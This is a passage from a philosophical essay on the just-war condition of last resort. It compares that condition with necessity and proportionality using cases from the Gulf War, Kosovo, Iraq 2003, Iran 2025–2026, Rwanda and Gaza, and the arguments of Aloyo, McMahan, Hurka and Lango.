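Critics of the war could cite Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told a Senate committee in November that if sanctions took twelve to eighteen months to work instead of six, avoiding a war would be worth the wait. In December William Webster, the director of the CIA, testified that the embargo had cut off more than 90 per cent of Iraq's imports and 97 per cent of its exports, but he saw no guarantee that hardship would change Saddam Hussein's mind. Supporters of the war added that Iraqi troops were looting Kuwait and killing Kuwaitis,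 and that the coalition might not hold together for another year.

This was a genuine attempt by most of the criteria above. Iraq could have met the demand to leave Kuwait, Washington said it would not attack if Iraq did so, and warships enforced the embargo. Its weak point was that the coalition stopped waiting well before the date by which Crowe thought sanctions might work. Webster's testimony gave reasonable grounds to doubt sanctions, but it was not clear and convincing evidence that they would fail. The better argument for war was that another year of occupation would have been worse than fighting, especially since the embargo was also harming Iraqi civilians.

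Defenders of the war sometimes point out that Saddam Hussein withstood sanctions for another twelve years, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. American presidents made clear in the 1990s that they wanted sanctions to stay while he remained in power, so he had little to gain by complying.

### The Rambouillet talks, 1999

In 1998 Serbian forces fought Albanian rebels in Kosovo and drove several hundred thousand people from their homes. After about 45 Albanians were killed at Račak in January 1999, Western governments summoned both sides to Rambouillet, near Paris. Talks opened on 6 February and resumed in Paris in March. The Albanians signed the proposed agreement on 18 March, Belgrade refused, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

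The draft agreement gave Kosovo autonomy under a NATO-led force, with an international meeting after three years to settle its final status. An appendix gave NATO personnel free passage throughout Yugoslavia, not only in Kosovo. John Gilbert, a British defence minister during the war, told a parliamentary committee in 2000 that the terms were intolerable, and deliberately so. Critics also note that the settlement of June 1999 confined the international force to Kosovo and dropped the three-year timetable.

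However, the appendix resembled terms that Belgrade had accepted for NATO's transit to Bosnia in 1995, and the Yugoslav delegation did not make it the main issue. Belgrade objected to any NATO force in Kosovo, and in March its delegates struck out much of the political text. Belgrade accepted the June terms after eleven weeks of bombing, so they do not show what it would have accepted in February.

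The commission's stricter rule applies here because Kosovo was a conflict between a state and an insurgent minority. Belgrade was certainly intransigent, but NATO could have removed the passage clause with little loss, and a refusal of the amended text would have been much better evidence that further talks were hopeless. Washington also made clear that it would bomb if the Albanians signed and Belgrade did not, which gave the Albanians a strong reason to sign and little reason to compromise with Belgrade. Western governments could still argue that Serbian forces were massing and that there was no time for another round. That argument rests on the danger of delay, not on the fairness of the talks.

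### Inspections in Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and UN inspectors returned on 27 November. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, complained in January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March he reported better cooperation, including the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. He told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

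The American and British governments replied that Iraq had evaded its obligations for twelve years, and that it was cooperating only because an army stood on its border, which could not stay there indefinitely. The second point is fair, but it also counts against the invasion. If the army was a threat in Lango's sense, the threat was working, and the governments had to weigh the burdens of keeping it in place for some months against those of a war. Iraq was not carrying out a massacre that spring, and it could hardly rebuild an arsenal with inspectors in the country.

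It is doubtful that Washington would have accepted successful inspections as an alternative to war. Its declared policy was to remove Saddam Hussein, which no inspection could achieve. Many officials were also so sure the weapons existed that they took each empty site as a sign of better concealment. Inspections could not succeed on those terms, because any result would count against Iraq. In London, according to leaked minutes of a July 2002 meeting, the foreign secretary proposed an ultimatum on inspectors and noted that it would help the legal case for force.

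Investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years before. On an evidence-relative test, this finding does not condemn the decision to invade, because ministers did not know it at the time. But they did know in March that the inspectors were getting results and had asked for months more. A British public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that the war was not then a last resort. Of the wars of 1991, 1999 and 2003, the 2003 war most clearly fails any standard of last resort that requires more than the opinion of those who want to fight.

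### The attack on Iran, June 2025

The United States and Iran began talks on Iran's nuclear programme on 12 April 2025, after President Trump set a 60-day deadline. On 27 May he said the two sides were close to an agreement. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next scheduled round of talks in Oman, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month.

Supporters of the attack could argue that delay helped Iran. At the end of May the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had a record stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and on 12 June it declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The deadline had passed, Washington wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran insisted that it had a right to enrich.

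None of this shows that the talks were hopeless. Two months is a short time to reach such an agreement. Diplomats needed about twenty months to get from the interim accord of November 2013 to the nuclear deal of July 2015, and the interim accord limited Iran's programme while they talked. An Iranian news outlet reported that Iran made a similar offer in April 2025, to cut enrichment temporarily to 3.67 per cent in return for frozen assets and permission to export oil. If that report was accurate, Washington had a way to make waiting much less risky.

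Last resort concerns whether an adequate alternative remains, whoever is pursuing it. The American talks were therefore relevant to Israel's decision, although its defenders may say that they did not bind Israel because it was not a party to them. Israel would have needed good reason to believe that the talks would fail, or that any agreement would leave Iran able to build a bomb. Israeli leaders did believe this, though their refusal to wait two days for the next round suggests that they were not looking for evidence against it.

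### The war of 2026 and its judges

Talks resumed on 6 February 2026. On 20 February Trump gave Iran a ten-day deadline, and a third round of talks took place on 26 February. The next day Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full verification. He expected talks to continue on 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, before the deadline expired, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

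The chief evidence that these talks were hopeless came from the American envoy, Steve Witkoff. He said that the Iranians opened by claiming an inalienable right to enrich uranium and remarking that their 460 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could make eleven bombs. *The Catholic Case for War with Iran* (Murray 2026) relies on this account. Murray, a priest and canon lawyer, accepts that war must be a last resort and thinks that this one met the Church's conditions. But Witkoff was describing an opening position, and parties usually move from those. Diplomats who knew the talks said that he had misunderstood the Iranian proposal, which included suspending enrichment for several years. The Omani minister had an interest in presenting his mediation as a success. Because the accounts conflicted, the evidence of hopelessness was not clear and convincing, and waiting until 2 March would have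 tested it.

Other verdicts barely depend on the talks. The American ethicist Marc LiVecchie defended the war in an interview reported in The Times Examiner's *Just War Expert Defends Trump's Iran Attacks*, which sets out Aquinas's three conditions. Last resort is not among them, so someone arguing from those conditions need not consider whether diplomacy could have worked. The Bulwark's *The Iran War Is Not a Just War* does include last resort, and argues that the war fails almost every test. In discussing just cause, it notes that neither government had published intelligence that Iran was about to use a weapon or sponsor a major attack. Without an imminent threat, a few more weeks of talks would have carried little risk. Pope Leo XIV has gone further and written that just war theory has too often been used to justify any kind of war. The Irish Times' *Pope Leo is right* (2026) takes up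 his remark and denies that there are just wars at all.

Talks were still needed after the fighting. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, but it soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz. JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him. Two days later he said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no deal, and complained of the Iranians that "all they do is talk". Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to revive negotiations on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

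Under Lango's principle, new strikes would need a new justification, and the earlier failures are poor evidence for one because two sets of talks ended when one side bombed the other. The bombings have also made a genuine attempt at negotiation harder. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 4 December that his country had been attacked three times during negotiations and was still open to dialogue. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports in *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* that Iran now wants compensation and a guarantee against further attacks before it resumes negotiations.

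## Does last resort add anything to necessity?

Not all philosophers include last resort among the conditions for going to war. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, lists the same six traditional conditions as Begby and colleagues, except that he has necessity in place of last resort. Hurka had already written in *Proportionality and Necessity* that last resort is really a necessity condition on the decision to go to war. On this view, a government that invades a province it could have recovered by negotiating breaks the same rule as an officer who shells a village he could have bypassed.

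McMahan's version of the rule is that violence is permissible only if it is the morally best means of achieving a just goal. He applies it to both sides in Gaza. He argues that the Palestinians have had just goals, but that systematic non-violent resistance would have served them better than violence, partly because Israel depends on American support and well-publicised peaceful protest would have won American sympathy. Many people would dispute this, but it is the kind of argument that others make under the heading of last resort.

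Uniacke argues more carefully in *The Condition of Last Resort* that last resort has the same structure as the necessity condition of self-defence but is a different condition, because war differs from a fight between two people and not all wars are defensive. (She also rejects Uwe Steinhoff's proposal to merge necessity into proportionality.) A woman who aims at her attacker's leg for his sake takes the extra risk herself, whereas a government that chooses a riskier peaceful option takes the risk on behalf of its citizens. A government that stops a massacre abroad is not defending itself, so it has to consider what would protect the victims. Hurka and McMahan can accept all this and reply that one general condition governs both cases but gives different results because the facts differ.

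In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, the American philosopher Henry Shue defines a last resort as the least evil means of resistance, which need not be the least violent. By this definition, war can be the last resort even when a peaceful measure is available, if that measure would do more harm. But most people who say that war must be a last resort mean that peaceful measures come first. Last resort might therefore add something to necessity, such as an order in which a government must try its options, a preference for non-violent means as such, or a heavier burden of proof on those who want to fight.

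### Aloyo's case against last resort

Aloyo (2014) tests the condition with an invented case in *The Last of Last Resort*, a working paper he later revised into *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*. A country has a just cause and only two ways of achieving it, which are equally likely to succeed. A war would kill 50,000 people and economic sanctions would kill 100,000. In each case, half of those killed would be innocent. Aloyo thinks the government obviously may not choose the sanctions, and he uses the case against several readings of last resort.

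Strict last resort requires the government to impose the sanctions, because it has not yet tried them. It also requires trying measures that could not possibly work. In the working paper's example, there are 26 states, A to Z. A is committing atrocities with weapons from B, and the other states can impose sanctions only on C to Z. Strict last resort would require them to impose those sanctions before intervening, even though the sanctions would not affect A or B.

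Aloyo uses "necessity last resort" for the view that war is permissible only if nothing else could achieve the just cause. A government then need not try the pointless sanctions on C to Z. But a peaceful option with even a slight chance of success makes war impermissible, and a government could almost never know that no such option existed. In the invented case the sanctions would work, so war is not the only means.

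On the reasonable-chance reading, which Coates and others hold, a government also need not try options that are nearly hopeless. Aloyo objects that this reading puts no limit on the harm that the peaceful option may do. The sanctions have a good chance of success, so on this reading the government must impose them, even though they would kill twice as many innocent people as war would.

Lango and the political theorist Simon Caney avoid this result by letting a government skip a peaceful option that would do more harm than the war. Aloyo agrees that a government may skip such an option, but thinks their reading makes last resort redundant, since proportionality, as Hurka understands it, already rules out the more harmful option. He also doubts that their reading should be called last resort, and in the working paper he called it "specious last resort" because it does not require war to come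 at the end of any series.

| Reading | War is permissible only if | Choice in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | the government has tried every peaceful option | Sanctions |
| Necessity, as Aloyo defines it | nothing else could achieve the just cause | Sanctions |
| Reasonable chance | peaceful options with a reasonable chance of success have had a reasonable time to work | Sanctions |
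| Reasonable | no peaceful option would achieve the just cause without doing more harm | War |

Aloyo's objection to the necessity reading depends on defining a necessary war as the only thing that could work. Necessity in the usual sense compares harms, and the sanctions are more harmful than the war, so it permits the war and forbids the sanctions. Aloyo reaches the same conclusion later in the working paper, where he uses Lazar's definition and argues that necessity conflicts with last resort in this case. His argument therefore refutes only versions of last resort that depart from necessity, and not Hurka and McMahan's claim.

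He has some textual support. Taken literally, McMahan and May's test of an equally effective peaceful means selects the sanctions. Both men probably assumed that the peaceful option would also be less harmful, as it usually is.

### Does the order matter?

The working paper assigns probabilities to Aloyo's case of an enemy who arms while under sanctions. Suppose sanctions have a 51 per cent chance of success, which counts as reasonable, while war has a 95 per cent chance and would put innocent people at the same risk. Under the reasonable-chance reading, the government must try sanctions first.

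The government's real choice, however, is between fighting now and imposing sanctions, then fighting if they fail. If the enemy does not arm, a later war still has a 95 per cent chance of success, and the plan of sanctions followed by war succeeds nearly 98 per cent of the time. But innocent people bear the risks of the sanctions in every case and of the war in about half, so the plan is roughly one and a half times as dangerous for them as fighting now. If the enemy does arm, a later war has only an 80 per cent chance of success and the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, which makes it both less effective and more dangerous than fighting now.

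So whether the government should wait depends on the chances, the harms and the effects of delay, which we already compare in judging necessity. It usually makes sense to try peaceful options first, because a government can still go to war after trying sanctions, but it cannot undo a war. If the sanctions in this example did almost no harm and the enemy could not arm in the meantime, necessity alone would be enough reason to try them first. When delay would be very harmful, necessity no longer favors waiting, and it is hard to see why a separate rule about order should require it.

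### Do sanctions kill more people than wars?

Aloyo needs only a possible case to show that last resort can conflict with necessity, but the conflict would matter little in practice if sanctions never killed on nearly the scale he imagines. His main real example is the UN embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003. He cites Joy Gordon, an expert on the embargo, who estimated that it probably killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, many of them children. Aloyo notes that the economist Michael Spagat and others dispute such figures, and he does not claim that a war would have been better.

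The case for the highest figures has since become much weaker. It relied heavily on a 1999 survey that the Iraqi government carried out with UNICEF. The survey showed the death rate of children under five more than doubling in central and southern Iraq, and it was the basis of the well-known claim that half a million children had died. Surveys after the fall of Saddam Hussein found no such rise, and in a 2017 review in BMJ Global Health, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 data.

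The embargo still impoverished millions of Iraqis and probably killed some of them, but it is no longer a clear example of sanctions killing more people than a war would have. The 2003 invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Aloyo also cites broader research by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found that major sanctions and major wars both shorten healthy life expectancy, and that the effect of sanctions is more than twice as large. More recent support comes from a 2025 study in The Lancet Global Health by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot. They compared death rates by age group in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, and estimated that unilateral sanctions (those imposed without the UN) were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, roughly five times the average number of battle deaths.

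There are several reasons to be cautious about this estimate. Governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already sliding into economic collapse, repression or civil war, where deaths would have risen anyway. The researchers used several statistical methods to correct for this, but these cannot remove the problem entirely. Weisbrot co-directs a Washington think tank that has long opposed broad American sanctions, which is a reason to want independent replication, though not to dismiss the result. Battle deaths also leave out civilians who die of hunger and disease in wartime. The researchers found no clear effect for UN sanctions, the kind Iraq faced.

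Even if the total is right, it covers dozens of countries, so it does not show that sanctions on a particular country would kill more people than a war against it. A government deciding between the two needs that comparison. It can also choose narrower measures, such as freezing the assets of ministers and generals, which are much less likely to kill anyone. So Aloyo is right that broad sanctions can be deadly, but a government will seldom have to choose between a war and sanctions that kill twice as many people.

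### Killing people and failing to save them

*Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* uses a more realistic example, the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aloyo imagines that, shortly after the killing began, negotiations had a reasonable chance of ending it within two weeks. In his scenario, an armed intervention would have killed half as many people as would have died during the talks, and most of those it killed would have been fighters who were fully liable. He thinks other governments should have intervened, although every reading of last resort except Lango and Caney's would have required them to negotiate first.

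According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Secretary-General cited estimates on 29 April 1994 that 200,000 people had died in the previous three weeks. At that rate, about 133,000 people, almost all of them innocent, would have died during two weeks of talks. On Aloyo's assumptions, the intervention would have killed about 67,000 people, at most 33,000 of them innocent.

Someone who holds the reasonable-chance reading would surely be right to reply that two weeks is not a reasonable time to wait during a genocide. But if the time allowed for talks depends on how many people die during them, this reading also compares harms and no longer differs much from necessity. Waiting would probably also have encouraged the killers. Human Rights Watch describes how the organisers used two weeks of international inaction to argue that their plan could succeed without a serious foreign response.

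A better reply to Aloyo is that he adds up deaths without considering who causes them. The killers would murder the 133,000, but the intervening armies would kill the 33,000. McMahan holds that there is a constraint against harming innocent people but no general constraint against allowing them to be harmed, and that the reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to prevent an equal one. Hurka likewise gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces.

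The question is how much more weight killing should have. Lucas (2025), replying to McMahan in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, reports that McMahan takes a ratio from the trolley case, in which saving five people can just about justify killing one innocent person as a side effect. By that ratio, an intervention that saved 133,000 people could justifiably kill at most about 27,000 innocent people, 40 per cent of the 67,000 deaths Aloyo imagines. Aloyo's assumption that fewer than half the victims would be innocent is therefore not quite enough to justify the intervention.

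This probably does not change the verdict on Rwanda. Many of the innocent people an intervention might have killed were already in danger from the killers, so intervening would have improved their chances of survival. The trolley ratio is meant for bystanders who gain nothing from the rescue.

The invented case of war and sanctions is harder. If the government imposing sanctions merely allows the resulting deaths, and killing is more than twice as bad as allowing a death, then sanctions are the better option after all. A state that stops selling its own goods to an aggressor is arguably only withholding a benefit. But a state whose warships turn back other countries' cargoes is doing harm, and the Iraq embargo worked this way. The Iraqi government shared the responsibility, because it refused a UN offer in 1991 to let it sell oil and buy food, and did not accept a similar scheme until 1996.

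Intention also matters. Suppose a government imposes sanctions to make civilians suffer so that they will overthrow their ruler. The government is then using their suffering as a means, which McMahan and Walzer both regard as worse than causing the same suffering as a side effect. The working paper argues that a military operation with that aim would violate non-combatant immunity, yet most readings of last resort would require a government to try such sanctions before going to war.

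McMahan is more favourable to sanctions in his later reply to Lucas, in *Israel's War Against Gazans* (McMahan 2025). He accepts that people who fail to oppose their leaders' wrongs may become liable to small harms, such as the effects of sanctions. That could justify higher prices and lost wages, but not deaths, and certainly not the deaths of children.

Whether broad sanctions are even non-violent depends on the definition of violence. Aloyo defines it as direct physical force against another person's body, so sanctions are non-violent. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed a much wider definition, which includes a death from tuberculosis when the person could not afford a readily available treatment. On that definition, sanctions that cut off medicine are violent, and a preference for non-violence gives no reason to try them before war.

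The difference between killing and allowing death is thus a good reason to prefer peaceful means in many cases, but it does not make last resort a separate condition. Necessity compares morally weighted harm, and a government that thinks killing is worse than allowing death can give killing more weight in that comparison. Last resort would add something only if a government still had to prefer the peaceful option when it and war were equal after weighting. The working paper denies that there is anything inherently special about violence. The published article is milder and grants that violence is generally morally objectionable, though sometimes the better option. That might justify a tie-breaker in favour of peaceful means, but exact ties hardly ever occur.

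### The burden of proof

Walzer instead argues that war should be the last resort because it regularly brings horrors that nobody predicted or intended. *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* replies that a government must already allow for such risks when it estimates a war's chances of success and its harms, and that other policies have unexpected effects too.

The reply is correct in principle. Suppose a war will most probably kill 20,000 people, but has a 10 per cent chance of drawing in neighbouring countries and killing 500,000. On average it would kill 68,000. Sanctions that would kill 40,000 look worse than the war if ministers consider only its most likely outcome, but better once they count the risk of escalation. Necessity, properly applied, therefore favours the sanctions, and no other condition is needed to reach that result.

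In practice, ministers tend to plan for the war they expect, and those who want to fight supply many of the estimates. The working paper concedes more than the article by suggesting a more conservative standard for war than for non-violent options, which comes close to accepting a special burden of proof.

Lango's principle includes such a burden, and Aloyo is wrong to say that it always leads to the same policy as a plain comparison of harms. Suppose that sanctions would kill 50,000 innocent people and a war would kill 45,000, and that the two are otherwise alike. The comparison favours the war, but under Lango's principle the government must prove that the sanctions would be substantially worse. A difference of 5,000 is hardly substantial, and no forecast is precise enough to establish it, so the government must try the sanctions.

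If the estimates are right, following Lango's principle leads to 5,000 more deaths. But if governments typically underestimate the deaths in their wars by a fifth of their own figure, the war would kill 54,000, and following the principle saves 4,000 lives. Whether the burden is justified therefore depends largely on whether governments tend to underestimate deaths, and the record of wars that ministers expected to be short suggests that they often do.

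As many people use the term, last resort adds a burden of proof to necessity. This burden settles how sure a government must be before it acts, which necessity alone leaves open. But the burden need not be part of last resort. Lango applies it to all the conditions for going to war, and McMahan could attach it to necessity without changing anything else in his view.

Some people will still want to keep the phrase "last resort" because of its effect on politicians. Aloyo replies that he knows of no good evidence that the condition has ever restrained anyone, and that politicians might examine sanctions more critically without it. He has no evidence for the second suggestion either. One advantage of the phrase is that it directs attention to things outsiders can check. Citizens can find out whether their government waited for the inspectors to finish, but they cannot easily check its estimate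 of morally weighted harm.

### Necessity while a war goes on

If last resort is simply necessity, it applies throughout the war, as Lango also thinks. In his reply to Lucas, McMahan treats necessity and proportionality as conditions on continuing a war as well as on starting one. Suppose a government goes to war to free a province, expecting 10,000 deaths, when the best alternative would have led to 15,000. A year later 12,000 people have died, and another 8,000 would die before victory. The enemy now offers to leave under supervision, and about 1,000 people would die because of the delay. Since the 12,000 are dead whatever the government does, it has to compare 8,000 deaths with 1,000, and it must accept the offer even though it was right to start the war.

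Continuing a war can also be necessary for a time even though the war should never have begun. A government that started an unnecessary war may find that withdrawing immediately would expose thousands of people to a massacre.

McMahan and Lucas disagree about the war in Gaza. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other attackers killed 695 Israeli civilians, 373 members of the security forces and 71 foreigners, and took 251 hostages. The war Israel launched in response had killed 68,229 people in Gaza by October 2025, according to the count McMahan uses.

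McMahan named nine things that Israel could have done instead of invading. Five of them were defensive:

- strengthening the barrier around Gaza
- stationing far more troops behind it
- improving the Iron Dome missile defence system
- repairing the intelligence services that had missed the attack
- working with Egypt to stop the smuggling of missile parts

The others were a temporary international peacekeeping force, a gradual end to the blockade of Gaza, the withdrawal of most West Bank settlers, and serious work towards a Palestinian state. He argued that even the first four or five would have left Hamas unable to kill anywhere near as many people again. He noted that Hamas had killed a total of 27 Israeli civilians in four earlier wars between 2008 and 2021.

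He also argued that the war had probably killed more Israelis than Hamas would have killed if Israel had only strengthened its defences. His figures, from October 2024, are 797 soldiers and police officers and 915 civilians, which appear to include those killed on 7 October itself. Without them, the toll is about 420 soldiers and police officers and 220 civilians. The gap is then smaller, but his conclusion still holds if the defensive measures would have worked.

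Lucas objects that this test would rule out nearly every war. Wars usually kill more of a country's people than inaction would and create resentment that produces new recruits for the enemy. If those facts make a war unnecessary, he argues, there are no just wars.

The objection misses part of McMahan's argument, because he compares war with other ways of achieving the just cause, not with inaction. A country under occupation might lose fewer lives by surrendering, but surrender would not achieve its just cause, so it is not an adequate alternative. McMahan claims that stronger defences would have protected Israelis adequately. If that is true, the war was unnecessary, but this implies nothing about wars in which no such option exists.

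It is much harder to say whether this is true. Israel had finished an expensive new barrier around Gaza less than two years before the attack, and the attackers broke through it in a morning. McMahan thinks the barrier failed because too few soldiers stood behind it. Defenders of the war also argue that if better fences are always an adequate answer to a raid, an enemy can attack, withdraw and face no serious consequences. Lucas says the measures might have looked like weakness and invited further attacks.

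McMahan can count deterrence among the benefits of a war, but he doubts that it lasts, because enemies reassess their options when governments change. He also considers it terrorism to welcome the deaths of civilians as a way of frightening others. Even if Israel had some reason to restore deterrence, a defender of the war has to show that a war on this scale was the least harmful way to do it. Lucas himself gives examples of operations against the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah that he thinks restored deterrence while killing few or no civilians.

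Lucas repeatedly objects that McMahan relies on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if Israel had acted differently. McMahan replies that nobody can judge necessity without them, before or after a war, and that Lucas makes one himself when he predicts that restraint would have looked weak. McMahan is right, because a claim that a war was necessary is a claim about what would have happened without it. Such claims are uncertain, which is a reason for caution on both sides, but if Lango is right about the burden of proof, the uncertainty counts mainly against the side that wants to fight.

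Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire in January 2025, and Hamas released more than thirty hostages over the following weeks. Israel resumed large-scale bombing on 18 March, saying that Hamas had refused American proposals to extend the truce and was still a threat. If last resort applied only to the original decision to go to war, the resumption would have raised no new question about alternatives. Necessity required Israel to show that renewed fighting was better than further negotiation, given that the ceasefire had just freed hostages whom months of fighting had not.

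The philosopher Quassim Cassam argued that Israel's only viable strategy was to fight until it had "crushed" Hamas, because Hamas failed five conditions for potentially successful peace talks. McMahan (2026), in *Peace in Gaza*, replies that Hamas may fail these conditions, but that Israel fails them more badly and that talks can succeed even if the parties do not meet them. Talks need not lead to a lasting peace to make continued war unnecessary. If they would free hostages and stop the shooting while Israel guarded its border, they might be an adequate alternative to another year of war.

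McMahan discusses a case from the Israeli philosopher Daniel Schwartz, in which a person could safely run away from a murderer but deliberately removes her own escape route, so that she must kill him or die. Killing him is then necessary only because of what she did. McMahan thinks this at least reduces how much harm she is permitted to do to bystanders in saving herself. He suggests that something similar applies to Israel, because it could have largely prevented the threat from Hamas by treating the Palestinians justly in earlier years.

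If last resort ignored how a government lost its alternatives, one that wanted a war could wreck the negotiations, let the sanctions lapse, and then truthfully say it had no other option. But Lucas resists applying this reasoning to Israel. A homeowner who forgets to lock his door may still resist a burglar, he points out, and the law generally limits self-defence only for people who provoke an attack or escalate a conflict. McMahan answers that Israel's failings were injustices, not carelessness, and compares Israel to a thief who faces a break-in by the owner of the stolen goods.

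The thief, however, is defending only himself and what he stole. Most of the people Israel was defending had not decided its policy towards the Palestinians, and some of them were children. Lucas points out that if past injustice reduces what a government may do in defence, some of the harm falls on citizens who had no part in that injustice. Otherwise the harm falls on bystanders on the other side, who had no part in it either.

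## Is necessity a comparative form of proportionality?

Even if last resort is just the necessity condition applied to the decision to go to war, that does not tell us what necessity is. Hurka thinks that it derives from proportionality. Lazar comes to a similar view by working through cases of individual self-defence, though his test and Hurka's can disagree about the same war. (Uniacke rejects the whole approach, because she denies that necessity is a matter of weighing values.)

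### Hurka's calculation

Hurka put the idea forward in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), partly in reply to Walzer's point that a government can always send another diplomatic note. He sets out the steps in *Proportionality and Necessity*. A government identifies a war's relevant benefits and harms by comparing it with a baseline, the situation without the war. The war is proportionate only if the net effect, benefits minus harms, is "sufficiently positive". In his example, a war to remove a brutal dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power, so the war saves 90,000 lives on balance.

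The government calculates the net effect of negotiation, sanctions and any other alternative in the same way. War is a last resort only if its net effect is better than that of every alternative. If an alternative would achieve all the same goods as war, the government could just compare the damage each would do. But alternatives usually achieve less than war would, or have a smaller chance of achieving as much, so the government has to calculate the net effect of each.

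Hurka also states the test as whether a war's additional benefits, compared with an alternative, justify its additional harms. He treats this as the same test in slightly different words, which is correct only if the government weights the harms before subtracting them. Suppose that killing one innocent person is as bad as failing to save five, as in the trolley case. A limited war would kill 1,000 innocent people and save 11,000, and a wider war would kill 2,000 and save 13,000. If all lives count equally, the wider war has the better net effect, 11,000 against 10,000. Yet its extra 1,000 deaths save only 2,000 more people, fewer than the 5,000 needed to justify them. If each death counts five times, the limited war scores 6,000 and the wider war 3,000, so the limited war is better on both versions of the test.

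Weighting also helps with the vague phrase "sufficiently positive". A war that kills 1,000 innocent people and saves 11,000 has the same surplus of lives as one that kills 100,000 and saves 110,000, but hardly anyone would find them equally easy to justify. If each death counts five times as much as each life saved, the smaller war scores 6,000 and the larger one −390,000, so a government could treat any score above zero as sufficient. Hurka does not name a ratio, but he thinks just war theory gives a great deal of extra weight to intended harm and rather less to harm caused as a side effect.

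### Which benefits and harms count

McMahan observes in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014) that any good an aggressor gains from victory cannot offset the harm to its victims. Hurka also excludes many innocent benefits. If war spending would end a recession, or bored soldiers would enjoy the fighting, that does not make a disproportionate war proportionate.

The benefits in the just cause itself clearly count. Hurka also counts the benefits of aims that cannot justify starting a war but that a government may pursue once it has a just cause, such as disarming an aggressor, deterring others and ending lesser forms of oppression. For example, he thinks most people would have opposed a war fought only to free Afghan women from the Taliban. But once the Taliban had sheltered terrorists who attacked the United States, the benefit to Afghan women counted in the war's favour.

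These additional aims can decide whether a war is a last resort. Hurka's example is the diplomacy before the Gulf War. Some governments wanted to negotiate an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait in exchange for concessions, perhaps over disputed islands on the border. The United States and its closest allies objected to rewarding aggression. Suppose negotiation would have freed Kuwait as surely as war, and war would have done 8 more units of harm. Negotiation is then the better option unless the war's deterrent effect outweighs those 8 units. The whole case for war would rest on deterrence, which is easy to claim but very hard to measure, and could not by itself have justified starting a war.

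Hurka suggests that economic benefits count if they result from achieving the just cause, but not if they result only from the means. He imagines that in 1990 Iraq had also seized Saudi Arabia and driven up the price of oil. Ending the occupation would have ended the damage to the world economy, and that benefit would have counted. A boom in tank factories would not have counted, because it would have come only from the means of fighting. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, is more permissive on one point. He thinks that if military action costs some enemy civilians money and happens to enrich others, the gains can offset the losses, even though the gains are not part of the just cause.

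Hurka excludes far fewer kinds of harm than of benefit. He counts nearly all harms, including damage to the economy, with a few exceptions such as the sadness of an aggressor's citizens at their defeat. But he gives the deaths of volunteer soldiers less weight than those of civilians, because the soldiers have accepted that the enemy may kill them, much as boxers accept punches. He thinks most people would permit a war in which 15,000 of a country's own soldiers died to save 10,000 of its civilians from terrorists. On that view, a soldier's death counts for less than two-thirds of a civilian's.

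### What would have happened without the war

A government that does not go to war will do something else with its money and attention, so there are many possible baselines. According to McMahan's *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed the simplest one in a 1991 article on the Gulf War, where he compared the war with whatever the state would most probably have done instead.

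Comparing a war with what the state would otherwise have done has unacceptable results. A government planning an immensely destructive war over a trivial wrong could defend it by saying that it would otherwise fight an even worse one. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, therefore argues that the baseline must contain a moral qualifier. Hurka, who cites him, considers only what the state could permissibly have done.

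Hurka's other modification concerns the good that a government could do with the money a war would cost. Suppose that two governments are considering the same war, with benefits of 40 units and harms of 20. One would otherwise spend the money on welfare for the poor, worth 30 units, and the other on tax cuts for the rich, worth 5. War is then 10 units worse than what the first government would otherwise do, and 15 units better than what the second would. Hurka thinks it absurd that a government should have less right to fight because it does more good at home, so he compares both wars with the least beneficial alternative that is morally permitted. If that alternative is the tax cuts, war is 15 units better in both cases.

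McMahan objects that the least beneficial permitted alternative might be a harmful one. Suppose a state is entitled to collect debts from poor countries, which would do 10 units of harm, and that a war would do 20 units of harm and 15 of good but leave the state unable to collect. The war's net harm is 5 units, which is 5 fewer than debt collection would do, so the relief to the debtors would make the war proportionate. McMahan thinks it arbitrary to let that relief offset the killing of bystanders.

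Hurka could reply that his rules exclude the relief, because it results from the state being too busy fighting, not from achieving the just cause. This seems right, but it makes the moralised baseline less important than it looked, because the same rule would stop a government from claiming credit for not fighting a worse war. The baseline would matter only for forgone goods such as the welfare spending, which Hurka counts at the lowest permitted level.

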